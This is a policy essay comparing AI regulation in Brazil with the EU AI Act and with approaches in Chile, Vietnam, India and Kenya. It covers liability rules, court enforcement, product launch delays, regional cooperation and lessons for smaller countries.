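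Data centres give a government something physical to regulate. In February 2024 an environmental court in Santiago, Chile, partly reversed the permit for a Google data centre because the review had not properly considered climate change and water. Google later said it would redesign the project to use less water. Brazil instead offered tax relief in September 2025 to data centres that met conditions such as using clean energy, but the measure lapsed in February 2026. Neither the Chilean review nor the Brazilian conditions concerned the models, and a developer can serve Brazilian users from a data centre in Virginia. Local data centres help legal enforcement indirectly, because they are valuable assets that a court in the country can seize.

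Brazil has no official testing of AI models before release, and even its AI bill would leave the tests to developers. India briefly tried a crude form of official control when its IT ministry told companies on 1 March 2024 to get government permission before offering insufficiently tested AI models to the public. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. Kenya chose an option that takes fewer resources. In November 2024 it became a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes, whose joint tests have included Swahili. Brazil was not among the founders.

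### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two routes. Companies may sell their EU-compliant version everywhere because maintaining two costs more, or other countries may copy the EU's laws. The first route depends on a large market, strict rules, a capable regulator, customers who will not go elsewhere, and the high cost of separate versions. Siegmann and Anderljung, writing before the AI Act was final, expected this effect for medical devices and some tools for managing workers, but less for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

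Evidence from Brazil suggests that companies can easily vary the services around a model by country. Meta switched off its generative AI features only in Brazil. Its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that could interpret images excluded companies based in the EU but not those in Brazil. The model itself is harder to vary by country because a developer normally trains it once, so the tests and protection of weights that the AI Act requires also cover the model that Brazilians use.

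Brazil therefore gets some benefit from European law without passing a law of its own. But the safety reports go to the AI Office, not the ANPD. The developer assesses systemic risks "at Union level", so it has no European duty to look for a fraud technique that works mainly in Brazilian Portuguese or for false claims about Brazil's voting machines. A Brazilian victim also could not use the AI Act to demand the results of the assessment.

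### What Brazil copied and what it didn't

The second route, copied laws, is easier to see in the text of the AI bill. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) groups Brazil with Canada and South Korea as countries that modelled their bills on the AI Act. The shared risk classes and the separate rules for general-purpose models support that grouping.

The AI Act's influence can explain only part of Brazil's AI lawmaking. *The Rise of AI Authorities* (Saverino, Trigo Kramcsak and da Rosa Lazarotto, 2026) dates that influence to before the Act was approved, and begins its account with Brazilian bills from 2019 and 2020. Those bills cannot have copied the Act, because the European Commission did not propose it until April 2021. Brazil's borrowing from the Act is clear from the jurists' draft of 2022 onwards.

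The Senate's text then moved away from the European model in several places. For example, it made the preliminary risk assessment optional and set no compute threshold. Other parts, such as the rules on compensation, originated in Brazil.

Mendes and Kira (2023), in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, rejected the view that the bill was a legal transplant. They pointed to its individual rights and liability rules, and tied both to Brazil's inequality, noting that 90% of the people arrested through face recognition in 2019 were black. Mendes had been the rapporteur of the jurists' commission, so she was defending her own work, but the text at the time supported her. The current text supports her less, because the Senate replaced the liability tiers and limited several rights to high-risk systems. The Senate did keep the rights chapter, although Senator Marcos Pontes had proposed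 a version in December 2023 that omitted both that chapter and impact assessments.

Even the rights are partly European in origin. Brazil's 2018 data protection law, which already let people request a review of automated decisions, drew heavily on the EU's GDPR. Saverino and colleagues use the term "GDPR mimesis" to describe how legislators repeat the GDPR's structure in new digital laws. Brazil's use of its data protection authority to coordinate AI regulation fits that description.

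The theory that Brazil copies European law fits platform law least. In a paper in Pinto, Oliveira and Moreira's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias I* (2025), André da Costa Ribeiro places the Supreme Court's ruling halfway between the American model, which favours free expression and markets, and the European model, which favours individual rights. That description fits the defamation rule, which is more lenient than Europe's, but not the duty to prevent seven kinds of crime, which is stricter than anything in the DSA.

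The GDPR also offers countries a reward for strong data protection. If the Commission judges a country's protection "adequate", as it did Brazil's in January 2026, that country can receive personal data from the EU without further safeguards. Saverino and colleagues point out that the AI Act offers no comparable reward, and Network Law Review's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* also predicts that the Act's influence will be limited. Without a reward, a government that copies the Act has little to lose by abandoning those rules later.

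### Four other countries

Chile has come close to doing that. President Gabriel Boric's government introduced a bill modelled on the AI Act in 2024, and the Chamber passed it after cutting it from 32 permanent articles to 18. His successor, José Antonio Kast, wants to replace it. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reports that the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill incongruous and looked instead to the United States and Singapore. In September she took a delegation to Washington to study other approaches, visiting the White House and NASA (Corvalán, *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca*, 2026).

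Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported that the finance ministry, the president's advisers and the ministry that manages relations with Congress then objected to the replacement, partly because of the cost of a tax break for technology firms. The Senate's committee stopped waiting and unanimously approved the existing bill in principle in November. It set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments, when the ministry was also due to present its replacement, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley*.

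The Chilean bill currently has four risk levels, bans social scoring and most live face recognition, and allows fines of up to about US$1.5 million. CNN Chile describes it as covering companies "domiciled" in Chile, whether national or foreign. On that wording, the bill might not cover a developer that sells access to its model from abroad, although it would cover the developer's Chilean customers. *La Cámara de Diputados de Chile aprobó un proyecto de ley* (Inversor Latam, 2026) reports that the Chamber has also passed a separate bill giving people a right over AI imitations of their face, body and voice, which their heirs could enforce after they die.

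Vietnam went further than Chile or Brazil by putting a general AI law into force, on 1 March 2026. The law has three risk levels. Providers classify their own systems and must notify the science ministry of medium-risk and high-risk ones before use. A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a contact point in Vietnam. If a high-risk system causes harm even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim, and may recover the money from the developer if their contract allows it. This rule is closer to the strict liability in Brazil's 2023 draft than anything in the Senate's text is.

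India has decided against a general AI law for now. Its IT ministry's November 2025 governance guidelines rely on existing statutes and voluntary commitments, propose a risk framework suited to Indian conditions, and suggest grading liability by a company's role, the level of risk and how careful the company was. But India is strict about platforms. Amendments in force since February 2026 require labels on synthetic images, audio and video, and cut the time for obeying a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three.

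Kenya has a national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, and a bill introduced in its Senate in 2026 would create an AI commissioner and risk classes. Its courts acted sooner. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal held that former content moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, and in April 2025 the High Court accepted jurisdiction over claims that Facebook's algorithms had spread incitement during the war in Ethiopia. Neither ruling decided whether Meta was liable.

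| Country | Risk classes | Duties on general-purpose models | Compensation | Platform rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | None in law; guidelines propose a framework | Mostly voluntary | Consumer and general law | Protection lost after ignoring an official order |
| Chile | Four, in a bill | Bill mainly regulates uses | General law | Separate bill on AI imitations |
| Vietnam | Three, in force | Law mainly regulates systems | Deployer pays for harm from high-risk systems, even without a breach | Removal within 24 hours of a government request |
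| Kenya | Proposed in a bill | None in force | General law | General law and suits against Meta |

None of the four has anything like the AI Act's duties for developers of the largest models. Their strict rules apply to content or to the local company that uses a system.

### Can courts do the work of a regulator?

Brazil's experience supports relying on courts, up to a point, because consumers can already sue without waiting for the AI bill to pass or for the ANPD to hire engineers. Judges decide what care requires based on the facts of each case, and a company that loses has a reason to fix the fault before the next claim. Kenya's rulings suggest that courts with fewer resources than Brazil's can at least make a foreign company appear before them.

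Courts are slow, though, when a case raises a new question. The Orkut case took fifteen years and the Facebook case almost eleven, although most claims never reach the Supreme Court and small claims courts are quicker. The woman in the Facebook case also lost the chance to find out who had impersonated her. Ribeiro recounts that the appeal judges cancelled an order to hand over the account's IP address, because Facebook only had to keep such records for six months and she hadn't asked for them to be preserved. Evidence about how an AI system behaved can disappear in the same way, since developers replace models every few months.

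Damages work less well against catastrophic harm. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing US$1 trillion, and the developer could pay at most US$100 billion. The expected harm is US$100 million, but the developer would expect to pay only US$10 million. A safety measure that cost US$50 million and removed the risk would be worthwhile for society but not for the company. The gap grows if the victims live in Brazil and the company's assets are in the United States, or if nobody can prove which model the attackers used.

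As a partial solution, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of much larger, uninsurable harm, so that developers pay for that risk before the larger harm occurs. Brazilian law does not generally recognise punitive damages. Collective moral damages could partly serve the same purpose, but a judge would need evidence of what nearly happened, which only the developer or a government tester is likely to have. For this kind of risk, a country without its own testing depends on the AI Office and foreign safety institutes.

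### Do copied rules fail where regulators are weak?

Andrea Saffie, a Santiago lawyer quoted by Deslandes, warns that European duties on documentation, testing and incident reports can strain regulators with limited resources and push innovation by small firms into the informal economy. Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025) make the case for Chile in more detail in *Ley de inteligencia artificial*. They argue that the EU already had strong data protection and cybersecurity law when it wrote the AI Act, while Chile has a small industry and fewer resources to adapt the rules. They add that classifying risk by use no longer works when one model can do almost anything.

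Their alternative is to leave the rules to each sector, drop the risk categories and apply general technical standards to how companies build models. Sector rules would suit a small state because a bank supervisor already knows the banks. The standards would be harder to enforce because foreign developers build most of the models Chile uses. Verifying how they built them also takes more expertise than checking whether a hospital has a doctor reviewing a program's results.

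Chile's bill would give enforcement to the new data protection agency, which was due to become fully operational only in December 2026. Saverino and colleagues doubt that the agency has the expertise to assess AI systems, and they see a different danger in Brazil, where many regulators would share enforcement. They think the GDPR's enforcement by separate national authorities has already produced conflicting decisions and heavy bureaucracy.

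These are predictions, since neither bill is law. The closest evidence, from data protection, is mixed. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, issued few fines, and those were small, but with a modest staff it changed how Meta trained its AI on Brazilians' data. A regulator needs a few good lawyers to order a company to stop until it explains itself, but it needs specialists, computing power and access to the model to judge whether that model could help someone build a weapon. A weak regulator can therefore enforce some copied rules well and others hardly at all, and a legislature can choose which ones to copy.

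### Do strict rules delay products?

Companies have held back AI products from places with strict rules, including Brazil. Google opened its chatbot Bard in 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU and Brazil, where it launched on the same day that July. In the EU, Ireland's data protection authority had asked Google for more information. The reason for Brazil's delay is less clear. Google was fighting the platform bill in Brazil's Congress at the time, but the country's data protection law may have mattered as much. Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to Brazilians in August 2024, about a year after its launch in the United States and Britain and less than three months after its EU launch.

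Other delays had several causes. Apple withheld Apple Intelligence from European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed the EU's digital competition law. The same update added Brazilian Portuguese, so Brazilians waited just as long to use it in their own language, although Brazil had no such law. When Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI restored it within a month, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

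These delays lasted from a few weeks to about a year. They hurt students and small businesses, and a year can separate several generations of models. But no AI law caused them, since the AI Act's duties on models did not apply until August 2025 and Brazil's bill has never been in force. This is better evidence of how companies react to legal uncertainty than of what a clear statute would do. A statute with a fixed checklist might even shorten the wait.

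Brazil's debate over how the bill would affect investment is sharpest on copyright. The bill would require companies to pay rights holders when they train commercial AI on protected works. The Rio Times describes this as stricter than the rules in the EU, Japan or the United States, and reports that critics fear it would drive AI development offshore. The bill was still at the Chamber stage in November 2026, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026).

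The critics' fear is plausible for Brazilian developers but less so for frontier companies, which already train their models elsewhere. If the payment rule did not cover training abroad, a start-up in São Paulo would have to pay for its data while an American competitor selling the same service in Brazil would not. Congress could avoid that by applying the rule to any model sold in Brazil, but that would risk the delays that other strict rules have caused.

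### Would acting together help?

Latin America and the Caribbean have about 660 million people, more than the EU, though their combined economy is little more than a third the size of the EU's. A company that could leave Uruguay without much loss would hesitate to leave the whole region.

The region has tried once to hold a frontier AI company to account jointly. In May 2023 the data protection authorities of the Ibero-American network, which links Latin American regulators with those of Spain and Portugal, began a coordinated action on ChatGPT. Saverino and colleagues found no later official initiative that would make it possible to measure the effect of the network's AI recommendations. In October 2024 governments meeting in Montevideo agreed a declaration on AI and a regional plan with five priorities, including regulation, but not every South American country sent a delegation. The declaration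 sets out commitments but gives no one the power to order a company to do anything.

Differences in national law make joint enforcement harder. Saffie notes that the EU began with harmonised rules, while Latin American countries have different laws on data, consumers, cybersecurity and competition. Peru adopted an AI law in 2023 and added detailed rules in 2025 that treat hiring programs as high-risk. El Salvador passed an AI law in 2025. Chile's government is moving away from the European model while other countries are copying it.

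Regulators could cooperate in a more limited way without a common law by sharing case files, as European data protection authorities do. When Brazil's ANPD found that Grok still produced sexualised images in its tests, that finding was equally relevant in Uruguay and Peru, and another authority could have relied on it instead of running its own tests.

### What a smaller country could take from Brazil

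Brazil's rules on compensation are the easiest part to copy because they need only ordinary courts. A country the size of Uruguay, with about 3.5 million people, could adopt strict liability for defective AI services, let victims claim the whole sum from any company involved, and require judges to shift the burden of proof when a system is too opaque to examine, as Article 37 of Brazil's bill would. A victim could then sue the local clinic or bank that used the model, since it has money in the country, and leave it to recover the sum from the developer.

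That solves the problem of collecting, but a small clinic cannot negotiate with OpenAI or Google over who bears the loss, and their standard terms will usually protect them. The law would need to give local firms a right to recover their share from the developer, and bar contracts from removing that right. Otherwise, the businesses least able to prevent a frontier model's faults would pay for them.

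Some of Brazil's narrower rules would also work well in other countries. Decree 12.976's two-hour deadline for removing intimate images and its ban on systems that generate them require little technical judgement. Another rule that would work well, though Brazil has not adopted it, is to require any company that has prepared a safety report for the AI Office to give a copy to the local authority before selling in the country. The Commission has to keep such documents confidential, but a company may hand over its own report. The cost would be low, and the regulator would know something about the model before receiving the first complaint.

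Local representation and blocking depend more on Brazil's size. The block on X worked because the company stood to lose a large market, and judges could collect the fines from bank accounts in Brazil. A company with no office and only a few hundred thousand customers in a country might leave. But size is not the only factor. In April 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a US$220 million fine on Meta, more than twenty times the AI bill's maximum. Meta had warned that it might have to close Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria, but it stayed. Nigeria has over 200 million people, but Brazil is a richer market and could set a higher maximum fine than the bill proposes.

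American retaliation would also hurt a smaller economy more. Brazil has kept its platform rules despite tariffs on part of its exports, and it sells much of its produce to China. A country that sends most of its exports to the United States could not do the same for long. It might prefer rules that private claimants enforce in court to rules that a ministry enforces by decree, because a lawsuit by an injured patient is harder to present as a trade barrier.

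The role of Brazil's Supreme Court is the hardest part for other countries to copy. Few courts can issue a rule that binds every judge in the country, freeze a company's accounts and have a network blocked within days. A country that gave its judges these powers would also need the judges to be independent. Critics say Brazil's use of the powers has concentrated decisions in one justice. Where courts answer to the government, the government can use the same powers to censor. Vietnam already requires the larger foreign platforms to verify their users by telephone number and remove content within 24 hours of an official request. A Brazilian-style duty to prevent "anti-democratic acts" would give a government like Vietnam's a broader tool against its critics, and that government could cite a democracy as the model.
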